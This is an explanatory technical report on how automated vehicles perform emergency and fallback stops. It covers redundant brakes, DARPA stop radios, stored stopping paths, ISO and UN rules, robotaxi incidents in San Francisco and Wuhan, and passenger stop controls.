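The supplier Bosch showed a design of this type in 2018. It combines an electric brake booster with the electronic stability control unit. Either one can slow the car on its own without anyone touching the pedal, and can vary the pressure to keep the wheels from locking, so the car remains steerable while it brakes.

Automotive IQ calls the Bosch system "fail-degrading", which is weaker than fail-operational. Ackermann defines fail-operational equipment as keeping at least its normal performance after a fault, and fail-degraded equipment as continuing with less. Reduced braking may be enough for an emergency stop, but the car travels further. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it needs 32 m instead of 16 m to stop from 50 km/h once the brakes are on. Ackermann applies these labels to particular combinations of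 faults, so the same car can be fail-operational when one pump breaks and unsafe when both do.

Two brake actuators that share one battery can fail together, so the power supply and data cables need backups too. The third-generation driverless test car that General Motors built with its subsidiary Cruise in 2017 had new fault-tolerant electrical, communication and actuation systems, according to Automotive IQ. Such duplication adds complexity. Each car had about 4,085 wires and 1,066 connectors, any of which could work loose.

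### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Removing power is a good fail-safe method for the stop button but a poor one for the whole car, because a driverless car can't steer once its steering motors lose power. Spring-loaded or pressurised brakes can still engage without electricity, but braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds from 50 km/h and 4.9 seconds from 105 km/h, and on a bend the car needs steering throughout. The steering, the brakes and their controllers must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, for at least that long. If the car has to leave the traffic lane before stopping, they may have to keep working for half a minute.

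The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built both kinds of stop into one radio control for its driverless races, the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005 and the Urban Challenge of 2007. The control had three settings: "Run" let the vehicle drive, "Pause" stopped it but let it continue its mission later, and "Disable" killed the engine, after which the team had to recover the vehicle. In its rules of April 2003, DARPA told teams that they did not have to develop an emergency stop, because the agency would provide and operate one for all of them. This was an early rule that people outside the team must be able to stop every unmanned entrant.

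At the Urban Challenge, a DARPA car followed each robot through streets shared with human-driven traffic, and the car's driver could pause or disable the robot by radio. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* reports that a robot truck called TerraMax stood still for about 20 minutes during a parking task, then suddenly accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed for a building. Race control called an "all pause", which halted every robot and every human-driven car on the course. An ADS stuck for that long might well have failed to end the trip properly by itself.

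DARPA could use a crude stop because it controlled all the traffic and could halt everything at once. Ackermann notes that where a vehicle came to rest depended on its location and what it was doing when the command arrived.

Organisers of robot contests have kept the requirement. The 2017 rules of the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), a student contest, required a "quick and complete stop" and had the judges hold the wireless control during the driving events. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* describes a three-tier system for a later contest in underground spaces. The second tier was a wireless receiver that DARPA supplied for every mobile robot heavier than 0.5 kg, partly so that staff could safely enter the course to collect the robots afterwards. The rules for the 2026 European land robot trials (ELROB, 2025) have separate sections on wireless and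 vehicle-mounted emergency stops.

### A stopping path stored in advance

If the main computer has failed, something else has to control the stop. Several researchers solve this by having the ADS plan ahead. While it still works, it continually plans a stop and sends the plan to a separate device. The taxi that Majstorovic and colleagues tested did something similar, generating a new safety manoeuvre at every step along its path. Two German projects developed the idea further.

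Ackermann's Safe Halt belongs to a German research project, UNICARagil, which built four driverless prototypes, including the taxi in the Munich tests. It works as follows:

1. During normal driving, the ADS plans a second path, from the car's current position to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point. Safe Halt stores the latest version.
2. A monitoring module checks what the ADS can still do. If the ADS can no longer continue the trip safely, the module puts Safe Halt in charge.
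3. Safe Halt quickly slows the car to a creep, follows the stored path out of the traffic and stops gently at the end.
4. Safe Halt's own sensors watch the path for obstacles. It can slow down or stop for one, but it cannot steer around it.

Safe Halt uses separate sensors, whereas the other systems Ackermann reviews use the main sensors or assume the worst about other road users. The separate sensors let the car travel some distance to a better place to stop even after the main ones have failed. Because the car creeps along, they don't need to detect objects far ahead.

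Safe Halt does not cover every failure. It needs working brakes, steering and power, as well as an estimate of the car's position and a controller to follow the path. It cannot activate itself, so it stays on standby if the monitoring module does not detect a failure. It also cannot read traffic lights or apply right-of-way rules, so the stored path must not cross a junction with signals. The ADS supplies that path, and Safe Halt checks it for obstacles but not for whether the car can drive along it. If the ADS had the road layout wrong before it failed, the stored path may be wrong too.

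Ackermann tested the system on closed sites with the project's prototypes. In the run plotted in the dissertation, the car followed a path about 30 m long at less than 1.4 m/s (5 km/h). It stopped for a soft dummy shaped like the back of a car, waited while someone pulled the dummy out of the way, then continued to its stopping place. Other tests used a real BMW and another prototype as obstacles. Safe Halt was meant to issue a new driving plan at least ten times a second, but a few plans came slightly late because its computer was not built for strict timing. It could not yet signal that the manoeuvre had ended or give the full set of warnings to other road users.

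The dissertation concludes that the concept works, but its tests did not cover the hardest part, the switch from a failing ADS to Safe Halt in a moving car. Every run began at a standstill with Safe Halt already in control. Ackermann recommends repeating the tests with that switch included and then validating the system in public traffic.

A second project dealt with the case that Safe Halt leaves out, a total loss of electrical power, for example after a lightning strike or a deliberate electromagnetic attack. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and several other German institutes and companies, describes a brake that needs no electricity once the failure has happened. A tank holds hydraulic fluid under pressure. A watchdog signal keeps a valve shut, and when the signal stops, the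 valve opens and the fluid applies the brakes. A master's thesis on a radio emergency stop describes part of this hardware, and a stop button that interrupted the watchdog signal could trigger the same brake.

Full braking can cause a car close behind to hit the stopping car, or make the tyres lose their grip, so the fluid passes through a second valve that limits its pressure. While the electronics work, a planning computer sets this valve at least four times a second to the pressure that would be safest if the car failed within the next fraction of a second. The valve keeps its last setting if the power fails. The device stores only this brake setting, not a path, and the planner calculates it as if the car will continue along its current curve.

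Timing matters when, for example, the car approaches a railway crossing. The planner first picks a brake setting that would stop the car before the tracks. Once that is no longer possible, it switches to a gentler setting that would stop the car beyond them. The pressure valve takes about 50 ms to move, and a failure during that time could leave the car on the tracks. To prevent this, a third valve selects full braking while the pressure valve moves. The extra planning raised the computing time from about 30 to about 120 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which still allowed eight updates a second.

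The researchers tested the brake and the planner separately. They fitted the brake to a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, using three valve settings. They switched off the anti-lock and stability systems, which would not work without power. On a good road surface, stopping distances under the same conditions varied by less than 6 m. In 36 other stops, made in a different car without the device, a person held the steering wheel straight. After 90 m, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position was just under 1 m, and the car typically stayed within a German motorway lane for the first 80 m.

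The results are weakest on steering. The planner relies on a mechanical lock to hold the wheel after the failure, lightly enough for a person to override it, but nobody had built the lock. The researchers tested the planner only in simulated traffic, where it avoided the opposite lane during a left turn and braked gently with a car close behind. They had no realistic model of how other drivers would react and could not estimate how much safety the system adds. The tests show that a car without electricity can stop in a fairly predictable distance, but not that it would stay in its lane on a bend with nobody holding the wheel.

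### Through the driving software or around it

The stops described so far depend on the car's equipment to very different degrees:

| Type of stop | What must still work | Where the vehicle can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-over request to the ADS | Almost everything | Any place that the ADS can find and reach |
| Safe Halt (Ackermann) | Safe Halt and its sensors, position estimate, path controller, steering, brakes and power | Along the stored path |
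| Hydraulic stop (Beyerer and colleagues) | Hydraulics, brakes and tyres | Along its current curve, at a distance set in advance |
| "Disable" in the DARPA races | Radio receiver and engine cut-off | Wherever it comes to a halt |

The lower a stop is in the table, the fewer failures can block it, but the less choice there is about where the vehicle ends up. A stop that passes through the ADS can bring the vehicle to a better place, but it can also fail when the ADS fails. A stop that bypasses the ADS still works when the software has frozen or is wrong. Adding a second copy of the ADS does not remove the problem because, as Ackermann points out, a situation that the designers did not foresee will make both copies fail.

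Which route is better depends on why people press the button. In the previous section's invented figures, a stop in the lane does 5 units of harm, pulling over does 0.5, and a missed failure does 100. This example also assumes that a faulty ADS fails to act on half of the stop requests it receives. If the ADS is faulty in 5 out of 100 presses, sending the requests through it causes about 300 units of harm and bypassing it causes 500. If it is faulty in 20 out of 100, the figures are about 1,050 and 500. The two routes cause equal harm at about 9 faulty cases in 100. A mature robotaxi whose passengers mostly want to get out would be well below that, and an early prototype with a trained safety driver could be above it.

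A designer can also combine the routes. The safety controller passes the request to the ADS first and watches the car's speed. If the car has not started to slow within half a second, the controller applies the brakes itself. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 m in that time. The controller needs its own speed sensor and its own connection to the brakes, or it will still depend on the ADS.

The speed check catches an ADS that ignores the request, but not one that slows down as requested while steering towards a cyclist it has failed to detect. A second press that bypasses the ADS would cover this case if the person knows about that option and has time to use it. But the person would then have to judge whether the ADS can still be trusted, and ISO 13850 requires a stop that people can use without first considering its effects.

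## Where the vehicle comes to rest, and when standing still is the danger

When a stop goes through the automated driving system (ADS), the system can control where the vehicle stops, which often matters more than how quickly it stops. The ADS selects the location during the minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that this condition is only the least risky state the vehicle can reach at that moment, and is not necessarily safe.

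### The manoeuvre step by step

The standard for these manoeuvres is ISO 23793-1. In it, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, not as quickly as possible. The ADS therefore does not simply brake hard, but keeps looking for ways to reduce the risk as it slows down. It may break a traffic rule if that lowers the risk, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. The standard covers light vehicles at levels 3 to 5 and leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer. In outline, a manoeuvre has seven steps:

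1. **Trigger.** Something prevents the ADS from driving on. ISO's examples are a failure of the ADS or the vehicle, a risk of leaving the conditions that the ADS was designed for, and, at level 3, a person who does not take over when asked. A temporary stop within those conditions is still normal driving.
2. **Check of remaining capability.** The ADS works out which brakes, steering motors, sensors and power supplies it still has.
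3. **Candidate places.** The ADS lists the places that it can still reach.
4. **Risk comparison.** For each place, it adds the risk of getting there to the risk of standing there until help arrives.
5. **Execution.** It drives to the best place, and may switch to another type of stop on the way if conditions change. Collision avoidance keeps running in parallel.
6. **Securing.** The vehicle holds itself still with the parking brake and warns other road users, usually with its hazard lights.
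7. **Call for help.** The vehicle tells a remote operator or a recovery crew where it is and what is wrong.

Once the manoeuvre has started, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. Under ISO's rules, a person must always be involved before the vehicle resumes its trip.

The candidate places differ in how much equipment the vehicle needs to reach them:

| Type of stop | What the ADS must still do | Main weakness |
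|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brake | On a bend, the vehicle may leave its lane |
| Stop in lane | Brake and steer | Traffic approaches from behind |
| Shoulder stop | Brake, steer, change lanes and check the space beside the vehicle | Traffic passes close by |
| Stop off the road, at an exit or in a parking space | Almost everything, for longer | The vehicle drives furthest with a fault |

ISO calls the straight stop type 1 and the stop in lane type 2, and the published standard gives detailed requirements only for these two. Part 2 of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a project registered in August 2024, covers the shoulder stop, which it calls type 3. A project description listed by BSI has five types because it counts a stop in an adjacent lane and a stop in a parking lane separately. In that list, the adjacent-lane stop is type 3 and the shoulder stop is type 4.

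If a failure leaves the ADS unable to control the vehicle at all, the vehicle relies on its failure mitigation strategy, which ISO treats as separate from the ADS, to stop in its path. The stored-path controllers in the previous section are meant to give such a vehicle a better place to stop.

A human stop command can enter the sequence at the first step. A British discussion paper of September 2026 lists termination by a remote operator, along with collisions and faults, as a reason for a vehicle to seek a minimal risk condition, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A stop command that bypasses the automated driving system skips the second, third and fourth steps.

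### Lane or shoulder: a worked example

Suppose that a car on a motorway develops a fault and help will take 20 minutes to arrive. All the figures here are assumptions chosen to show the method. In the traffic lane, the chance that another vehicle strikes the car is 2×10⁻⁴ per minute, which adds up to 4×10⁻³ over the wait. On the shoulder it is 10⁻⁵ per minute, or 2×10⁻⁴ in total. The car also runs some risk by driving on to the shoulder with a fault. If m is that added risk, the shoulder is the better choice when:

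m < 4×10⁻³ − 2×10⁻⁴ = 3.8×10⁻³

That is about 1 in 260. A car with working steering and sensors should reach a shoulder a few hundred metres away at far lower risk, but a car that cannot detect what is beside it might not.

The limit grows with the time that the car has to wait:

| Wait for help | Risk in lane | Risk on shoulder | Driving on is worthwhile if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 3.8×10⁻⁴ |
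| 20 minutes | 4×10⁻³ | 2×10⁻⁴ | 3.8×10⁻³ |
| 60 minutes | 1.2×10⁻² | 6×10⁻⁴ | 1.14×10⁻² |

If driving on carries a risk of 1 in 100, the car should stay in its lane when help is 20 minutes away but drive to the shoulder when help is an hour away. The best place to stop therefore depends partly on how many recovery crews are on duty, which the car's sensors cannot detect.

Collisions differ in severity, which the comparison ignores. A truck that hits a stationary car at motorway speed will usually do more harm than a car that scrapes a barrier while creeping to the shoulder, so accounting for severity favours moving. After a collision with a pedestrian, staying put can be safer. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that a person is under the car, driving on adds a risk of 2×10⁻², five times the limit for a 20-minute wait, and the injury would probably be severe. The car should then stay where it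 is, even in a traffic lane.

### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

The main international rules on these fallbacks are in UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with an ADS. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted it at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that use a different system of vehicle certification.

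Despite that vote, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected it to enter into force in about a month. But in the legal notice it sent to member countries on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft. The countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will not bind a country that has objected.

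The regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained to WP.29 in March that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring of vehicles in service (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

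The fallback rules likewise specify when the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's name for the minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The examples range from stopping in lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

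In April 2026, SAE International proposed clarifying that when a vehicle leaves the conditions its automated driving system (ADS) was designed for, the ADS must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with the traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). This would apply whether or not someone on board could take over. SAE wanted to correct the impression that a lower standard was enough for systems without such a person.

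A vehicle may try to stop somewhere safe and fail, and the reporting rules do not cover every such failure. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE notes that manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. A fleet whose cars regularly stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could therefore report no failures under this heading, though any resulting crashes might appear under another.

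In July 2026 the experts drafting the guidance removed provisions on the chosen stop location and agreed to work later on cases where that location may have contributed to a collision. Canada has since proposed naming the lane, shoulder and parking space as possible resting positions, and requiring the ADS to select one as well as attempt to reach it. The group working on such amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

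China's rules are more specific on at least one point. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires a level 3 ADS to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so one that can only stop in its own lane would not qualify. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Getting out of the stopped position

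Most research on minimal risk manoeuvres ends once the vehicle is standing still. Kröger and Brettin, of ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Braunschweig, study what happens next in an August 2026 paper submitted to an IEEE journal, and find that few rules cover it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause has gone. The researchers found no rules on how to remove a vehicle when the cause remains, or on whether a vehicle with a partial fault, such as the loss of its backup power supply, may drive on.

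Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might make a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are failures, such as a broken sensor or a lost radio link, and some are changes on the road, such as flash ice. Others arise when the vehicle reaches the limits of its design or when something happens that the designers did not consider. The reason affects what should happen next. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, but one with damaged steering needs a truck to collect it.

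A remote operator may return the vehicle to traffic, leave it where it is, or have it drive slowly to a better place. If it has stopped in a motorway lane, there is a strong case for moving it, but the researchers describe several ways that could make matters worse. The radio link may fail halfway, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have become used to a stationary car may be confused when it starts to move.

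Delay also reduces the benefit of moving the vehicle. In the example above, an operator who needs 15 of the 20 minutes to understand the situation can avoid only the last five minutes of exposure in the lane. Driving to the shoulder is then worthwhile only if it adds a risk below 9.5×10⁻⁴, a quarter of the original limit.

To explore such decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons. Each tree starts with one cause, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final state. A group of up to eight knowledgeable people developed the trees in two brainstorming sessions.

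In most of the cases, the vehicle could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its design limits, so the researchers ask whether someone outside the vehicle should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the vehicle returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system. Even a stop on the shoulder could become unsafe as the traffic changed.

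The researchers conclude that help from remote operators and people at the roadside seems indispensable while automated cars are being introduced. Better self-checks might later let the automated driving system plan its own way out. The trees support a need for such help but do not show how often it would arise, because the branches have no probabilities. The risk levels in the diagrams are also only illustrative. The study considers privately owned cars, and a fleet could have further problems, such as too little room on the shoulder for every vehicle that needs it.

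Kröger and Brettin also suggest that an ADS should perhaps not drive on a road if its only stop there would be unacceptable. A long tunnel without a shoulder might be an example. Such a rule would avoid a choice between two bad options, but it could rule out many ordinary roads where human drivers also break down. An operator could instead allow the trip when traffic is light or a recovery crew is nearby.

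### What public incident records show

Robotaxis have already stopped in bad places. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 entries from news reports, a city transport agency, a legal filing and a California State Assembly hearing, and sorts them by whether the weakness seemed to lie in perception, planning or control.

Several entries describe vehicles that avoided a collision but then got in the way of traffic or emergency crews. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, robotaxis pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

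Tandon and colleagues conclude that stopping alone is not enough, and that vehicles also need to understand instructions from people at the scene and from remote staff. The incidents support the first conclusion well. Even one robotaxi blocking a ramp shows that a car can follow its fallback design and still be a hazard.

The collection cannot show how common such stops are. Five of the 11 entries come from one hearing in April 2024, and one concerns a food delivery robot rather than a car. In at least two, the vehicle kept moving when it should have stopped, and one of these vehicles drove away from police. The collection also omits stops that went well, which would rarely make the news. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They describe it as an attempt at a representative sample but do not explain how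 they selected the cases.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

The best-known case in the collection is easy to misread because Tandon and colleagues describe it in two different ways. They write in their text that a driverless car ran over a pedestrian and came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm", but their table describes a pedestrian dragged under the car after a human driver had hit her. The car dragged her because it did not stay stopped.

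On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

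Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent found that the ADS had misclassified the crash as a side impact. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the ADS did not track them. The car therefore pulled over as if it had been in a minor collision and only needed to clear the lane.

Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, and it would have looked better than stopping in lane if nobody had been under the car. The error was in the information used to compare the two options. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have had good reason to stay stopped and look for her.

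In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. According to the recall notice, the software could make a car pull out of traffic when it should remain stationary. A better rule is for the ADS to stay where it is after a collision unless it has good evidence that nobody is under or against the vehicle. The rule needs this exception because a car that has brushed a motorway barrier, for example, may be safer on the shoulder.

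A remote operator probably could not have prevented the dragging, because it lasted only a few seconds and the operator would have had to understand what had happened before sending a command. A stop command also adds little when the vehicle has already stopped, unless it latches, as a factory emergency stop does, and prevents the ADS from driving off again.

Much of the later official action concerned what Cruise told the authorities. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. The US road safety regulator found that Cruise's early crash reports left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped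 funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

Two years later, stationary cars were the problem in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers, and traffic signals went dark across a large part of the city. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Tandon and colleagues briefly note that human drivers had to swerve around the stopped cars.

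Waymo explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but that they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they see. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars, which had not broken down, added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It also said that its cars had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the software could handle many such junctions without a long stop.

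Asking for help can cause the delay. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Suppose each request takes an operator one minute and 300 cars ask at the same moment. The team can answer 70 cars a minute, so the last ones would wait about five minutes, and they might have to ask again at the next dark junction. Any team sized for a normal day will fall behind when conditions change across a whole district at once.

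This weakens the case for human guidance as a general remedy for bad stops. Human advice can free a single confused car, but in a blackout cars need the same advice at thousands of junctions, and it would be quicker to send it to every car in advance. In response, Waymo announced an update that would tell its cars about a regional power failure so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

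Under ISO's definition, a car that waits briefly for advice within its design conditions has not begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the distinction makes no difference to the driver behind it. Rules that count only minimal risk manoeuvres could miss the kind of stop that caused the trouble in San Francisco.

### The Wuhan outage, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. Separate faults would hardly stop so many cars at once, so the cause must have been something they shared, such as a network service or a piece of software. Backup brakes and sensors in each car do not protect against that kind of failure.

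A mass halt is also more dangerous per car, because limited recovery crews leave cars waiting longer. Suppose 100 cars stand in motorway lanes with the strike risk assumed earlier, 2×10⁻⁴ per minute. If crews cleared every car after 20 minutes, the expected number of strikes would be 0.4. If they can clear only ten cars every 20 minutes, the average wait is 110 minutes and the expected number rises to 2.2.

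A fleet operator can reduce this danger by making sure each car can finish its manoeuvre without the shared service. A car that loses its connection but still has working sensors, steering and brakes could drive to the shoulder by itself. If the shared fault is in the driving software, the car may be unable to do even this, and a simpler, differently built controller has to take over. Sending each software update to only a few cars at first would also limit how many stop together.

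The Cruise and Wuhan cases call for opposite responses. The Cruise car needed to stay where it had stopped, even in a traffic lane, because moving was certain to hurt someone. An undamaged robotaxi stopped in a fast lane with nobody near its wheels should move if it can, because every further minute there adds risk. A universal instruction to halt would be wrong for that robotaxi, just as the instruction to clear the road was wrong for the Cruise car, which followed it.

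### Injuries from hard braking

Even a stop in the right place can hurt people if it is too abrupt. In 2026, news reports described test drivers injured when the automated cars they were supervising braked suddenly. Unlike a person who brakes, a supervisor or passenger has no warning to brace, and may be leaning forward or looking to the side.

Sudden stops are more dangerous for passengers without seat belts. In February 2020, a passenger on a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, fell from her seat when the vehicle stopped suddenly at low speed. The US road safety regulator then suspended passenger trips on the same manufacturer's shuttles in ten states. Sudden stops can also hurt people outside the vehicle. The regulator investigated Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox in 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into the back of its test cars, which had braked unexpectedly. Zoox later recalled 258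 vehicles to update their software.

How hard the vehicle brakes can determine whether the driver behind can stop in time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second (13.9 m) apart. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², that car needs 36.9 m to stop.

| Braking of the car in front | Its stopping distance once it brakes | Room for the car behind | Result |
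|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 12.1 m | 26.0 m | Collision at about 41 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 24.1 m | 38.0 m | The car behind stops about 1 m short |

The gentler stop avoids the collision from behind but takes 12 m more road. If a pedestrian is standing 15 m ahead when the brakes engage, only the harder stop avoids hitting them, so it is the right choice even with a car close behind. If the vehicle is stopping because a sensor failed and the road ahead is clear, hard braking creates an unnecessary risk of a collision from behind.

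An ADS that monitors the traffic behind it can choose between hard and gentle braking, and ISO's aim of the safest achievable stop requires this judgement. An emergency stop that bypasses the ADS has to use a braking force set in advance. A force high enough to protect a pedestrian ahead makes false stops more dangerous for the car behind, while a lower force makes the stop less effective in a real emergency.

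## Stop controls for passengers

A robotaxi passenger may smell smoke or see a flooded road before the operating company knows about it. With no driver to ask, the passenger has to signal the automated driving system (ADS) to stop. Each company decides how passengers do this and how the vehicle responds. In June 2026, American regulators proposed letting manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Passengers could then stop those vehicles only with whatever control the company provides.

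### What riders can do today

A Waymo passenger who wants to get out early taps "Pull over" in the phone app or on the car's screen, according to Waymo's rider instructions, *In-car features*. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, unless the rider cancels the request. Support staff may call to check that everything is all right. In Waymo's Ojai vehicles, riders can also ask Google's AI assistant Gemini to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026).

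All of these are requests to pull over. The instructions list no control for an immediate halt and give no maximum time for reaching a safe place. If the nearest one is 20 seconds away at 50 km/h, the car travels another 280 m, which matters a great deal if the cabin is filling with smoke. Waymo does tell riders, in its advice on interrupted rides, that the car itself may pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when it determines that this is safest.

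Some ways of requesting a stop also take longer than others. Suppose a rider needs six seconds to unlock a phone, open the app and find the button. At 50 km/h, the car travels 83 m before it receives the request. A fixed button that the rider can press within two seconds would cut this to 28 m. A voice assistant may suit someone who cannot see or reach the screen, but the software has to detect the request over cabin noise and interpret it correctly.

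Some of Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, which the company tells riders not to touch. A reporter who rode in a Waymo Jaguar in Austin, Texas, wrote in PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* that the ride stops if anyone sits in the driver's seat or touches the wheel or other controls. A rider might therefore be able to stop the car this way, but Waymo does not offer it as an emergency control, and the rider would not know whether the car would stop in its lane or look for a parking space first.

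Tesla has relied on employees in the car. When it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, with on-screen buttons to make the car pull over or stop immediately in its lane. Unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, the monitor could not take over the driving. Someone paid to watch the road should notice more than a rider looking at a phone, but research on supervisors suggests that the monitor's attention will fade as failures become rare.

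The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* reports that Tesla still used monitors in some form when it was testing its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Without a monitor, passengers will be the only people on board who could ask the car to stop.

Amazon's Zoox vehicles have no manual driving controls either. Funk and O'Neil (2026) report in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* that the company received federal approval in July 2026 to charge for rides, subject to state and local permission. It may deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years. Each vehicle's four seats face inward, so some riders travel with their backs to the road ahead and are unlikely to see a hazard there in time. For them, a stop control is mainly useful for emergencies inside the vehicle.

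### Emergencies that have nothing to do with the driving

Passengers have reasons to stop the vehicle even when the ADS has not failed. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, gives the examples of a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence between passengers, and an outside event such as an earthquake or a bridge collapse. In each case, the ADS may be working as designed but not detect the danger.

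The earlier formula for the net benefit of a stop control counted only failures of the ADS. With these emergencies included, it becomes:

net benefit = p × q × H + e × r × K − f × h

The new term is e × r × K, where e is the number of emergencies that do not depend on how well the ADS drives, r is the chance that a passenger uses the control in time, and K is the harm that stopping avoids. In the earlier invented example of an improved ADS, the net benefit was −80 units per million kilometres. Suppose two such emergencies occur over the same distance, passengers use the control in time in 90% of them, and each stop avoids 50 units of harm. The new term adds 2 × 0.9 × 50 = 90 units, which raises the net benefit to 10.

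A better ADS does not make cabin fires or fights less common. Passengers can also notice a fire next to them without watching the road for hours, so r can be high even when q is low. As the driving improves, the case for a passenger control therefore holds up better than the case for a supervisor.

Stopping can also be the wrong response to an emergency. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports on riders threatened by people outside the car. These riders would want to get away, and stopping would help the people threatening them. A Waymo spokesperson said that riders in this position can, among other options, call 911 through the app, speak to support staff or change the destination.

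Violence between passengers is harder to plan for, because the attacker can press the stop button as easily as the victim. The victim may also be safer if the car drives on to a busy, well-lit place. Someone who can talk to the passengers, or see them on a camera, can help decide whether to stop or drive on. In a fire, waiting for that person to answer wastes time. Because they serve different emergencies, a call button and a stop button cannot fully replace each other.

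### How the consortium would have the car respond

In its 2019 paper, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that commercial driverless taxis have an emergency stop that is "reasonably accessible and always available" to passengers. Its other principle is that designers should protect the feature against foreseeable misuse and abuse where possible, because a fast stop may leave the car in a traffic lane. In outline, the car would respond as follows:

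1. It confirms the request at once, by slowing down or announcing that it is about to stop.
2. It looks for a stopping place that is immediately available, preferably outside the traffic lanes.
3. If there is none, it makes a controlled stop in its current path or lane.
4. It may switch on its hazard lights and stay put until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to continue.
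5. It may warn passengers that other vehicles could be passing close by.

If the car might stay stopped indefinitely, it should also have a way to hold still without power.

The difference from a pull-over request is in the second and third steps. The car ends its search if no place is immediately available, whereas a car that is pulling over can keep looking until it finds a suitable one. The paper does not define "immediately", and a designer could reasonably choose a limit of two seconds or ten. At 50 km/h, a car travels 111 m farther in ten seconds than in two.

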